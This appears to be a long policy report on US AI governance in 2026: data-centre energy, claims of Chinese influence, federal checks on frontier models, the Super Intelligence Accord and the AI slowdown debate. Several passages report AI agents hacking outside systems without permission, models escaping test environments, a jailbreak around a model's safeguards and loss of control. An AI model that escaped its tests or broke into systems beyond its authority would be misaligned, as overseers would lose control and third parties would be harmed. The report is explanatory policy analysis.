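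CSIS estimated how much energy the United States would need to make weapons during a long war in the Indo-Pacific. It broke each weapon down into materials and multiplied the weight of each material by the energy needed to produce a kilogram of it. Titanium takes 361 megajoules per kilogram, about 14 times as much as steel. At wartime production rates, the total was 17.4 petajoules a year, five times the estimated baseline.

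The CSIS estimate equals 4.8 TWh a year, or an average of 0.55 GW, which is less than the 0.7 GW that half a million AI chips draw. CSIS thinks the estimate is too low because it covers only some weapons and leaves out final assembly. But even three times as much would be about 1.7 GW, while developers plan 48.5 GW of data centres in PJM's region, equal to 30 per cent of the region's 2025 summer peak. CSIS also says the country has enough energy for wartime production.

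The difficulty is getting the energy to particular factories. In February 2021 a winter storm left Texas so short of power that three chipmakers had to shut their plants to keep homes supplied. They lost hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of silicon wafers and weeks of production. In 2022 a large aluminium smelter in Kentucky stopped work for 9 to 12 months after its power costs tripled. Both cases show that arms suppliers can lose production in peacetime when power becomes scarce or expensive, though CSIS does not blame data centres for either.

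Commercial data centres could weaken arms production, even though both supposedly serve national security. They take up spare capacity on the local grid and push up its price. An energy company executive quoted by Utility Dive said that a factory drawing 10 MW in PJM's region paid about $6,000 a month for capacity in 2024 and will probably pay about $70,000 a month in 2028. In a war, the government could probably use the priority powers in the Defense Production Act to put a smelter ahead of a commercial data centre, but it could not do much for a smelter that had already closed because of its electricity bill.

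CSIS describes this conflict inconsistently. At one point it says data centres compete with the defence industry for the same generation, transmission and gas, and at another it says the challenge is to build a grid for both. The American Gas Foundation paid for the study, which recommends faster permits for pipelines as well as power lines. That funding is a reason for caution about the recommendations, but it doesn't change where the titanium plants are.

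CSIS recommends that the government give smelters, steel mills and chip factories the legal protection that critical defence facilities have for their electricity supplies. This is in tension with Trump's 2025 reactor order, in which he told the Energy Secretary to seek the same status for some AI data centres, because priority is less useful in a shortage when more users have it.

### The claim that China is behind the opposition

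On 31 August 2026, Trump wrote that "China could not be happier with this anti Data Center movement" and that communities should refuse data centres only if they wanted to end up "backwards and poor" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Led by Trump, GOP Extol Data Centers*). His claim that China benefits from the opposition is plausible. He has also said of the opposition that "a big part of it is China", which is a different claim and needs evidence that China helped to cause it.

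Republicans in Congress had made the second claim in June. Members of the House Energy and Commerce Committee wrote to the FBI's director and two White House advisers about "evidence that strongly suggests foreign influence campaigns", as quoted in Gizmodo's *Republicans Claim Anti-Data Center Movement Is a Chinese Psy-Op*. They asked for a briefing by 18 June on how the administration was investigating and responding, according to E&E News' *Republicans probe China's influence in data center opposition*. On 10 June Senator Tom Cotton asked the Justice Department to open its own investigation, according to his office's *Cotton to DOJ* (2026).

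Five organisations have published most of the evidence. Andy Masley's *I'm very skeptical that China has played a meaningful role* examines the evidence from four of them in detail. Axios' *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (2026) covers the evidence from the fifth, the social media company X.

| Publisher | What it found | What weakens it |
|---|---|---|
| American Energy Institute, April | 12 groups that oppose data centres had received over $39 million from foreign donors | The donors are European, and gave mostly for general causes such as climate, often over ten years or more |
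| Bitcoin Policy Institute, May and June | Groups close to Neville Roy Singham, a Marxist billionaire in Shanghai, campaigned against data centres | Most of their material appeared after local opposition had begun |
| OpenAI, June | Two clusters of accounts, apparently in China, used ChatGPT to write posts about power prices and tariffs | Most posts got little or no response |
| Alethea, July | Chinese, Russian and Iranian state media mentioned data centres about 700 times in six months | Most of the Chinese coverage was open, and much of it seemed to be for readers in China |
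| X, August | About 200 suspected Chinese accounts posted about data centres | They were 0.1 per cent of the 200,000 suspected accounts that X identified |

Cotton's letter shows how people can exaggerate these findings. He wrote of a network of foreign actors "led by the Chinese Communist Party" and mentioned more than $2 billion for American advocacy groups. That money came from European donors, who gave most of it over about ten years to hundreds of organisations. Kevin O'Leary, an investor who wants to build a 9 GW data centre in Utah, accused local opponents of working for China. On 25 June he admitted that he had no evidence against the groups and people he had named.

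Masley thinks much of the opposition to data centres is misguided, so he has no obvious reason to make excuses for it. His best argument is that local opponents had already blocked or delayed $64 billion in projects by mid-2025, when most of the Singham groups' articles on data centres began to appear. He also traces the popular complaint about water to articles in Bloomberg and the New York Times from May 2025.

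Masley does find one clear case of influence. In Prince George's County, Maryland, the Party for Socialism and Liberation, whose leaders overlap with those of Singham's nonprofits, led the campaign against a data centre. It collected 20,000 signatures, and the county paused its permits. But the Bitcoin Policy Institute did not establish that Singham funds the party, and described American opposition as "real and mostly homegrown". Experts interviewed for WIRED's *China Didn't Make People Hate Data Centers* likewise thought any foreign interference was probably adding to existing tensions.

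Masley's review can cover only known operations, and he admits that the most effective operations may remain secret. But a hidden Chinese campaign is unlikely to be the main cause of the opposition, because polls show such a large shift in opinion. In August 2025 the news outlet Heatmap found registered voters evenly split on having a data centre built near them. By May 2026, 21 per cent supported it and 71 per cent opposed it. A campaign would have had to reach tens of millions of people to cause that, and the known ones reached almost nobody.

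Other polls show the same direction but different levels of opposition. The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg survey found 61 per cent opposed to a local data centre in August 2026, up 12 points since February and March. Gallup had already found 71 per cent opposed in March. Because pollsters word their questions differently, changes within one series are more informative than comparisons between two. Opposition also crosses party lines. Basu (2026) notes in *Let data reign* that 54 per cent of Republicans in the Annenberg survey were opposed.

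People who worry about catastrophic risk from AI have faced the same accusation. In April 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders held a panel on the existential threat of AI. Two of the four speakers were Chinese researchers, including Zeng Yi, who had warned against an AI arms race in People's Daily. The Bitcoin Policy Institute called the event "the culmination of an influence campaign" linked to Sanders's bill for a national moratorium on data centres. But Sanders had demanded a moratorium in December 2025, after more than 230 environmental and other groups asked for one. His bill would also ban exports of advanced computing hardware to countries without equivalent AI safeguards. Masley says these would include China, and it is hard to see why Beijing would campaign for such a bill.

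Investigating covert accounts is reasonable, and Cotton accepted that Americans have valid concerns about energy costs. But when officials treat all opposition as a security threat, they make a complaint about an electricity bill look like help for an enemy. Few people outside Washington seem convinced. Jim Prosser, a communications consultant in Silicon Valley, told Axios that if Texas's Republican governor and New York's Democratic one agree on something, "it's probably not a Chinese psyop".

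### Could public opposition cost America its lead?

Jeannie Salo (2026) argues in *Backlash against data centers could cost the US its AI edge* that domestic opposition can matter for national security. Salo, who runs an energy consultancy, wrote the piece for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. She says the United States could lose the AI race by failing to build the infrastructure, even if its engineers stay ahead. She cites 75 major projects, worth more than $130 billion, that developers delayed or cancelled amid local opposition in the first three months of 2026. In August, Axios similarly called public opposition a clearer danger to AI than China or shortages of energy or chips.

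Salo is right that a country can end up with too few data centres without deciding to stop building them. Each town has good reasons to refuse, since it gets the noise while the benefits of AI go to users everywhere. She calls the public's concerns legitimate and says many companies arrive without explaining what a community will gain.

The $130 billion figure is weaker evidence than it looks because it includes delayed projects as well as cancelled ones. Some refused projects also move elsewhere. After Tucson, Arizona, rejected a $3.6 billion data centre, the developer took it to land outside the city. Trump has argued that "there are plenty of other places that want them". If he is right, a town that refuses a data centre hurts itself more than the country, though this becomes less true as more states follow New York.

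Salo's account of what the country could lose is also speculative. She imagines American forces in 2030 waiting for computing power delayed by permit disputes, while an adversary uses AI to redirect its supplies in hours. That could happen only if the military needed the delayed sites, and most of the disputed projects are commercial. She also imagines a cluster of chip factories moving to Malaysia after a local moratorium, but Hochul's order exempts manufacturing.

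Salo's main remedy is to explain more clearly and persuasively what AI offers communities. In a private memo, the Republican Party's Senate campaign organisation similarly urged the industry to explain who benefits and who pays, warning that data centres were hurting Senator Jon Husted in Ohio.

Sofi replies that communication can't settle who pays when a planned data centre is never built. Sofi instead proposes that FERC bring state regulators into a formal process, as it did for transmission in 2021. They would agree on when a proposed data centre is certain enough to include in a forecast, what financial commitment it needs, and who covers the cost if it never opens. In April the US Energy Information Administration said it planned a mandatory national survey of data centres' energy use. If the survey also covers infrastructure costs, as Sofi recommends, Congress could check whether the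 companies that signed the Pledge are paying them.

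## US government checks on frontier models in 2026

Through 2025 the Trump administration mostly cited national security as a reason to build AI faster. In June 2026 it took two American models off the market, citing national security, and then asked OpenAI to hold back a third model.

### How Mythos changed the administration's position

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding flaws in software. Anthropic gave it only to a few partners, in a programme called Project Glasswing.

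An attacker can use a software flaw until the maker writes a fix and users install it, so a model that finds flaws quickly helps whoever gets it first. Banks and hospitals that get the model a few weeks early can repair their systems, but if criminals or a foreign intelligence service get it at the same time, they may break in before the repairs are finished.

Officials who had dismissed "hand-wringing about safety" could easily accept this danger because it involved a human enemy and familiar targets, and did not require them to believe that AI might escape control. *Trump, Xi to huddle in China as AI race heats up* (Shapero and Nazzaro, 2026) reports that by mid-May Trump and his advisers had grown more worried about new models, and that Mythos was forcing them to rethink their AI policy.

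The White House invited AI executives to a signing of the executive order in late May, then abruptly postponed it, according to Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026). The May draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a new model, while some people in the industry wanted 14. Trump settled on 30 in the order he signed on 2 June. He also added the Commerce Secretary to the officials the agencies had to consult, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

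### What the June order asks of developers

Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), told agencies to set up the following process within 60 days:

1. The National Security Agency (NSA) runs classified tests of models' cyber abilities. Its director decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
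2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is working on meets that threshold.
3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that they can use the model early to protect critical infrastructure.

Under the order, the 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, so the public could wait considerably longer than 30 days. Some summaries, including King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*, instead describe the 30 days as coming before public release.

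Trump also told the Treasury to form a clearinghouse where companies and agencies would share the work of finding and fixing software flaws. He wanted rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities to get AI tools to defend themselves, including covered models where appropriate.

The order rules out using this section of it to create a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Just Security, a legal affairs site, pointed out that Trump could not lawfully have created one through the order, because he cited no specific law allowing it. The White House said on social media that it was not overseeing AI models, because oversight would have "chilling effects on free speech and innovation". Patrick McSpadden, a retired Air Force intelligence officer, praised Trump for avoiding "a de facto licensing system".

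### The letter to Anthropic

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to stop all foreign nationals from using its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, even if they lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. Fable 5 was the public version of Mythos 5 (Brennan Center, 2026). Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone until 1 July.

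The department gave no details of its concern in the letter, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way to get around Fable's safeguards.

David Sacks, the White House's former lead adviser on AI, gave the government's account. He said a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated the jailbreak, and that it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Press reports identified the partner as Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic. Sacks said officials had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and had used export controls only after the company refused.

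Anthropic said that the jailbreak amounted to asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws. The company said this had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find.

Without the demonstration, outsiders can't tell who was right about how serious the jailbreak was. Anthropic's broader objection was that nearly all new releases would stop if one narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model. Britain's AI Security Institute had found ways around the safeguards of every system it examined, which suggests that Anthropic was right about this. A workable rule would need to specify how much harm a jailbreak must make possible before a model is recalled.

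The government's motives were also in doubt. Anthropic and the Pentagon had been in a legal fight since February, and the Pentagon had tried to label the company a "supply chain risk". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the letter. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) says the government reportedly had no plans to control other models with similar cyber abilities.

### Is using a model an export?

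The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. The requirement applies immediately, without public consultation. Officials had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Rozenshtein writes that this was the first time the government had enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the letter, which Bloomberg published on 16 June. The department cited a rule about military intelligence users in a few countries, such as China, Russia and Venezuela, but applied the ban to foreigners from every country. It also cited a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

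The ban on foreigners using Fable inside the United States relied on the "deemed export" rule. When an American company releases controlled technology to a foreigner in the country, the law treats the release as an export to that person's home country. It is unclear whether Fable's users receive any technology, because they get answers but never see the model's weights or code. The department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service that these rules do not cover.

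Officials could reply that a rival can learn a lot from a model's answers through distillation, in which a developer asks a model an enormous number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories, including DeepSeek, of doing this. But the deemed export rule leaves out finished computer programs, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work out the source code from them. According to the Harvard essay, it is therefore hard to see why the mere possibility of distillation should turn a chatbot conversation into an export.

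Rozenshtein was more sympathetic to the government and called the authority plausible. An answer that helps someone build a tool for cyberattacks might itself count as controlled technology. That reasoning supports banning certain answers better than banning the whole model, unless Anthropic's filters don't work. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, which suggests many members thought existing law did not cover it.

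By rescinding Biden's chip rule, which included controls on model weights, the administration had also given up a legal tool that might have helped. A control on weights would not have applied to ordinary customers, since the weights stay on Anthropic's servers, but it would have applied to Anthropic's foreign employees. Rozenshtein notes that those employees might include people needed to fix the problem that worried the government.

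The company Legion Legaltech challenged the directive in court on 23 June. It argued, among other things, that a model's output is informational material, which some sanctions laws protect.

### GPT-5.6 and licensing in practice

On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government, although it had planned to open the model to everyone. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the limited release "bad news" and said the government had requested it. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI also did not want such a process to "become the long-term default". Twelve days later, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch.

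In mid-July officials also began deciding which companies could have early access to the newest models, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). The government did not need a legal order this time. A White House official denied that the government approved releases.

Adam Conner calls the result a "de facto" licensing system in *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an October article for Lawfare. He had set out the argument in August in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress. No single step amounted to licensing, he argued, but together the steps let the president set the standards, choose who got early access and decide when the public could use a model. Developers had seen what happened to Anthropic, so a request from the government carried an implicit threat.

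The Center for American Progress is close to the Democratic Party, but some people on the right agree with Conner. Dean Ball, who helped write Trump's AI Action Plan, called the June order a disguised licensing regime when Trump signed it, and concluded in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) that events had proved him right.

"Licensing in practice" seems a fair term for the summer of 2026, though it rests on only two cases. A developer can lose a lot of business while it waits for a judge. The term is still open to a reasonable objection, because a company that operates without a required licence breaks the law, whereas OpenAI could have refused the request, and the order's own disclaimer would have helped it in court.

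Two weeks later, officials also restrained OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor, over GPT-5.6, which further weakens the theory that they only wanted to punish Anthropic. However, they sent OpenAI a request before its launch, while they gave Anthropic an order after its model had reached hundreds of millions of people.

### The framework that the public cannot read

Officials finished the voluntary framework around the 1 August deadline but did not publish it. Only the participating companies can see it, according to the AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook*. Conner says this makes it unclear which models the framework covers and whether developers may still share models with foreign governments. The second question directly affects Britain, whose AI Security Institute helped test Fable's safeguards before its launch.

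Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the documents under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and then sued (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). In September it narrowed its request to the framework, the terms for companies joining the clearinghouse, the names of the trusted partners and the legal authority for these arrangements.

On 30 October the government withheld in full all 30 records it had found, a total of 60 pages, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). One was the framework, a seven-page document dated 31 July. The government cited exemptions for classified information, material that other laws keep secret, and privileged internal documents.

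Some secrecy is sensible, because a developer that knew the test questions could train its model to do well or badly on them, and the questions might point attackers to useful techniques. Neither reason explains why the public can't know which law the government is relying on. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests keeping the tests classified but publishing a simpler threshold, based on computing power or capability, so that developers know whether the government will review their models.

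### The Accord and the new name for AI

During the summer, several companies disclosed that their AI agents had broken into outside systems without permission. The White House responded on 29 September with the Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump signed with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, now part of SpaceX.

The one-page agreement calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", as Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports. Press accounts, including the Free Press Journal's *President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* (2026), list them as follows:

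- **Internal controls.** A company has processes to make its models behave as intended and to fix problems promptly.
- **Internal monitoring.** It watches for failures of those controls.
- **Independent audits.** Outside evaluators check that the controls and monitoring work, and that models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
- **Board oversight.** An independent board supervises the work.

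Trump called the Accord "morally binding". It has no penalties, and companies can apparently choose their own evaluators and keep the findings private, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact* (2026). Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the Accord but called it only "a start".

On 3 December the White House announced that the six companies would form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so auditors will start work a month before they have a common standard to audit against. Still, the public can check progress against these dates, and the original page had none.

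On the day he signed the Accord, Trump also ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" (White House, *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence*, 2026). He had complained that "artificial" made the technology sound "fake". The order did not change the legal definition of AI, though Trump asked Congress to adopt the new name.

The name can cause confusion because researchers use "superintelligence" for AI far beyond human ability, which does not yet exist. The official term also covers spam filters, so an official who promises "safe Super Intelligence" may mean only that a government chatbot works properly.

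### Three proposals in Congress

Anthropic has said the government should be able to block unsafe models through a process set out in law. On 4 June Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft of a federal AI law, according to the law firm Spencer Fane. By December members of Congress had put forward three major proposals, which Transformer compares in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), but none has become law. Each of the three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and leave stronger state laws in place.

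| | Can the government block a dangerous model? | Main difference from the others |
|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | No | Voluntary, with auditors the companies hire |
| FRONTIER Act (Trahan) | Yes | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Yes | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Yes | Government evaluators work inside companies, and developers are liable for harm their models cause others by unintended actions |

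The MONITOR Act comes closest to the licensing that Trump's order disclaimed. The SAFE AI Act would go further in other ways by letting the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start. The Accord is faster because companies can hire auditors within weeks, while a bill with one Republican backer may never pass.

### Which dangers fit the security frame

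Cyberattacks fit a national security framing most easily, because they have an attacker and a victim, and the NSA already employs people who know how to carry them out. Foreign access also fits, since export law exists to keep technology from foreigners. Weapons fit too, but the June order covers them poorly. Its benchmark measures only cyber abilities, so a model that excelled at designing biological viruses but was mediocre at hacking would not count as covered unless officials added biology to their secret framework.

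Loss of control fits less well because it can happen without an enemy. The order's checks begin when a developer prepares to share a model, but a model can escape or cause damage while the developer is still testing it or using it internally. The NSA's tests would help somewhat, because a model that is good at hacking is also better equipped to break out of a test environment. But they measure what a model can do when asked, not whether it would do so unprompted.

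Mackenzie Arnold of the legal research group LawAI said after the summer's incidents that voluntary reports from companies had "proven insufficient". Arnold wants mandatory incident reports, investigations and more information about how companies use models internally. The Accord addresses unintended hacking, which makes it broader than the June order in this respect. But the government used its legal force against foreign users and relied on voluntary commitments to address the models' own behaviour.

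The national security frame works worst when the government itself makes mistakes. If officials misjudge a jailbreak, secrecy prevents outsiders from correcting them, and the security label discourages courts from trying. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, warned in May that a government that vets models before release can extract concessions from companies, including limits on speech. Conner imagined officials giving one political party early access to a model before an election and refusing the other. There is no evidence that this has happened, but because the framework is secret, the public would have no way to find out. Conner wants mandatory disclosure, judicial review and possibly a congressional override whenever a president restricts a model.

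### Do checks help China?

RANE, a risk analysis firm, argued in June that limits on American models threatened to slow innovation and "hand Chinese rivals a victory". But Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at Carnegie, thinks the United States can regulate AI without losing its lead.

China's rules support Sheehan's position. Baidu waited six months to release its chatbot, far longer than the 12 days between GPT-5.6's limited release and its approval. Chinese developers are also still short of chips, and American tests would not give them more chips.

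RANE's argument is stronger on foreign sales. A hospital or bank outside the United States lost Fable overnight because of a letter it had no chance to answer. European leaders fear this kind of dependence. Its managers might now prefer a slightly worse Chinese model whose weights they can download, since no government can switch it off. The damage came from abruptly withdrawing a model already in use, and requiring developers to pass a published test before release would largely avoid it.

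## The refusal to slow AI in September 2026

The federal checks that began in June 2026 dealt with one model at a time. In September, the heads of the largest American AI companies asked for the whole industry to slow down. President Trump refused because he thought the United States would lose its lead over China.

### Amodei's call and Trump's answer

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published a long essay on 12 September. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports his warning that within 6 to 12 months AI might be able to direct swarms of autonomous agents powerful enough to take over the internet. He wanted companies to stop competing for technical supremacy, accept outside scrutiny and slow down together while safety work caught up. He did not think one company acting alone would be enough. He asked democratic governments to coordinate safety standards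 and negotiate with authoritarian powers such as China.

*Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Amodei also promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic and asked the US government for an antitrust waiver. Without a waiver, competition law can treat rivals who agree to hold back a product as a cartel. Sam Altman said the same day that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitments. Elon Musk of xAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft also backed the idea.

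Amodei's essay was itself a securitising move. He declared a very large threat and asked for an exemption from ordinary law to deal with it. He needed the government to accept this claim, but the president did not.

ABC11's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes Trump's answer to reporters on 13 September at his resort in Doonbeg, Ireland. He conceded that "we can put guardrails", without specifying any, but said that "negative forces" were "bringing up things that won't happen". He said the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins".

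By 14 September Trump had also posted on Truth Social, his social network, that the only safeguard the country needed was a "strong and smart (high IQ) president". In another post he asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. That day he phoned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who was on stage at a conference in Los Angeles. Trump told the audience that the warnings were "a hoax" and that robots would not take over the world. Huang, whose company would probably sell fewer chips if the AI industry slowed down, has also dismissed the risks as overblown.

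The idea of the president as a safeguard has some merit, since Trump's officials got two Anthropic models off the market in June with a single letter. But a president can act only on dangers that someone has told him about, and developers usually learn of them first.

David Sacks, Trump's former lead adviser on AI, argued more carefully, accusing Amodei of "regulatory capture", meaning that an established company wants rules that hold back newer rivals. He also pointed out that Anthropic would face huge liability claims if its products enabled a damaging cyberattack. He wrote that any company frightened by its own unreleased models could slow down, and told such companies to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission".

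Sacks is right that nothing stops Anthropic from slowing down alone. Amodei doesn't rely on that because he expects competitors to carry on, the same reason Trump gives for not slowing down the United States. Someone who accepts this reasoning for countries should take it seriously for companies too. But Congress can bind all American companies at once, while nobody can bind both the United States and China.

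The companies' motives deserve some suspicion, because warning about AI's dangers can also be a way to advertise its power, and by late September Anthropic was preparing to go public at a valuation of $2 trillion. But the call had support well beyond one company's management. In July, 1,134 employees of AI laboratories signed a letter asking the government to build the means to pace development, and in early September OpenAI's chief scientist said no laboratory had solved alignment well enough to keep scaling at full speed.

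In Congress, House Speaker Mike Johnson wanted "some guardrails" so that AI "doesn't run away", but said that losing the edge over China "would be a national security threat". Hakeem Jeffries, the leading House Democrat, wanted "decisive action now" to slow development. Neither said what Congress should do. KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies* reports that by 28 September Johnson had ruled out a moratorium, saying "we'll lose the race to China".

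The public was more open to a slowdown. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll taken from 17 to 20 September, 55 per cent said it would be good to slow AI development, and 73 per cent worried that companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm.

Trump cited a security threat to justify leaving things as they were, rather than to justify doing something unusual as governments usually do, so he needed no legal power.

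### Talks with China from May to November

Amodei wanted negotiations with China, and the US and Chinese governments had already agreed to talk. Their earlier talks on AI, in Geneva in 2024, had made little progress. In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, Singer (2026) explains that the two sides had come to discuss different things. The Americans sent technical experts to talk about extreme risks, while the Chinese sent foreign policy specialists who wanted the United States to lift its export controls.

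Singer, who studies China at the Carnegie Endowment, thought a narrower conversation had become possible by May 2026 because Chinese researchers now took extreme risks seriously. Shanghai AI Lab had developed its own tests for them, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said the results resembled his company's. Singer suggested that the governments start by comparing how they test models, including how they run red teams, which try to make a model misbehave. They should not share specialist knowledge in fields such as biology, or the prompts that extract sensitive data.

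Trump and Xi said little publicly about AI when they met in Beijing that month. Trump told reporters afterwards that they had discussed working together on safety standards, and his trade representative said chip export controls had not come up, according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed*. On 19 May, China's foreign ministry announced that the two leaders had agreed to start a government dialogue on AI, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. The United States had not issued a similar statement when CSIS published its analysis, though Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had listed the planned AI talks among the visit's most important results.

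Bessent, who took charge of the talks on the American side, was an unlikely advocate of restraint. In June he called China getting ahead the "biggest risk" for the United States on AI (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology, thought the two sides might at best agree on basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model (quoted in Washington Examiner, 2026, *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*).

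On 16 September, three days after Trump spoke of "things that won't happen", Curi and Caputo (2026) reported in *Scoop* that Bessent saw the United States as open to discussing "shared risks" with China. On 20 September Bessent met Chinese officials in Manhattan and proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents that threaten national security. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he left chip export controls out of it. *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (Sedensky, 2026) quotes him as wanting more transparency "between the No. 1 and the No. 2 AI powers in the world".

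Xi then came to Washington for a three-day summit. On 24 September he urged safeguards to keep AI under human control, while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). Two days later both governments announced a channel for AI incidents and faster work on military crisis communications. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports no major breakthroughs but cites analysts who thought the new working groups could help stop disputes from escalating.

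The White House also announced a regular "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's new name for AI, with the next exchange due by November. Stan (2026) points out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House did not say what would count as an incident.

An alert channel could be valuable even without a definition. If an American model escaped from a test, as two of OpenAI's did in July, and broke into a Chinese power company, Chinese officials would at first see what looked like an American cyberattack. A quick, credible explanation might keep them from retaliating. But the channel would help only after something had gone wrong, and only if American officials were willing to admit an embarrassing failure to a rival. The president calls such failures a hoax, which does not encourage officials to admit them.

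On 26 September, the day Washington and Beijing announced the channel, Trump said the United States "is not going to be putting on brakes", according to *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026). His reason was that "when you're leading, you don't open it up to each other". On 29 September he said that working with Xi on governing AI would make it harder for American companies to build better products than Chinese ones. A few hours later he signed the Accord, which asks American companies for voluntary controls. Michael Kratsios, his science adviser, warned that dialogue with other countries "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

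These statements are more consistent than they first seem. Trump accepted warning a rival about an accident, which does not slow the leader down, but refused a shared limit on development, which would.

Trump kept to that position in November. Before the next meeting, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and "for keeping human judgment firmly in command". He also wanted the dialogue to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump opposed global rules for AI at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, while Xi again called for coordination on safety. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI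 regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) adds that Trump warned regulation could hamper innovation.

Xi's appeals are not strong evidence of Chinese restraint, because a country that is behind in AI gains if the leading country slows down. But they make it harder to claim that China would refuse to discuss a slowdown.

### Does a lead make talks possible?

Bessent feared China getting ahead but also led the talks with it. These positions are consistent if an American lead makes talks possible. On this view, China negotiates because it can't expect to win outright, and the United States can negotiate because a concession would not put it behind. If China were level or ahead, American officials would be afraid to make concessions, and Chinese officials would have less reason to ask for them.

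Nuclear history gives this argument little support. In 1946, when the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, it proposed international control of atomic energy under the Baruch Plan. The Soviet Union rejected the plan and built its own bomb. The two countries signed their first treaty limiting nuclear missiles and defences against them in 1972, when their arsenals were much closer. A government that is behind may suspect that an agreement will keep it behind.

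A lead also gives the country ahead a reason not to make a deal. Trump gave this reason for saying he would "rather not integrate". The American lead can't easily justify both holding talks and refusing what the other side wants to discuss, unless the talks stay narrow.

One way to widen them would be to offer China chips in exchange for safety commitments. The journalist Sebastian Mallaby thinks the United States should consider loosening its export controls in return for a safety pact, according to the news site Domino Theory. Triolo argues that publicly accusing China of making progress through theft and evasion "will make technical safety dialogue harder, not easier". Singer rejects the trade. Its weakness is that China would have the chips for years whether or not it kept its promises. But by leaving chips out altogether, Bessent left out what China wanted most in 2024.

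### The race argument at its strongest

Trump gave the race argument in a few words. A fuller version combines three claims.

If AI can improve itself quickly, the first country to develop such AI might gain a permanent military advantage. Its rivals could not recover from this as they could from losing a market to a competitor. Leopold Aschenbrenner, the former OpenAI researcher, feared that superintelligence could keep a dictatorship in power indefinitely.

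Governments cannot easily verify that a rival has slowed AI development. Satellites can count missile silos, but from outside, a data centre training a dangerous model looks much like one serving customers. An agreement to slow down would therefore give a side that cheated an advantage over one that complied.

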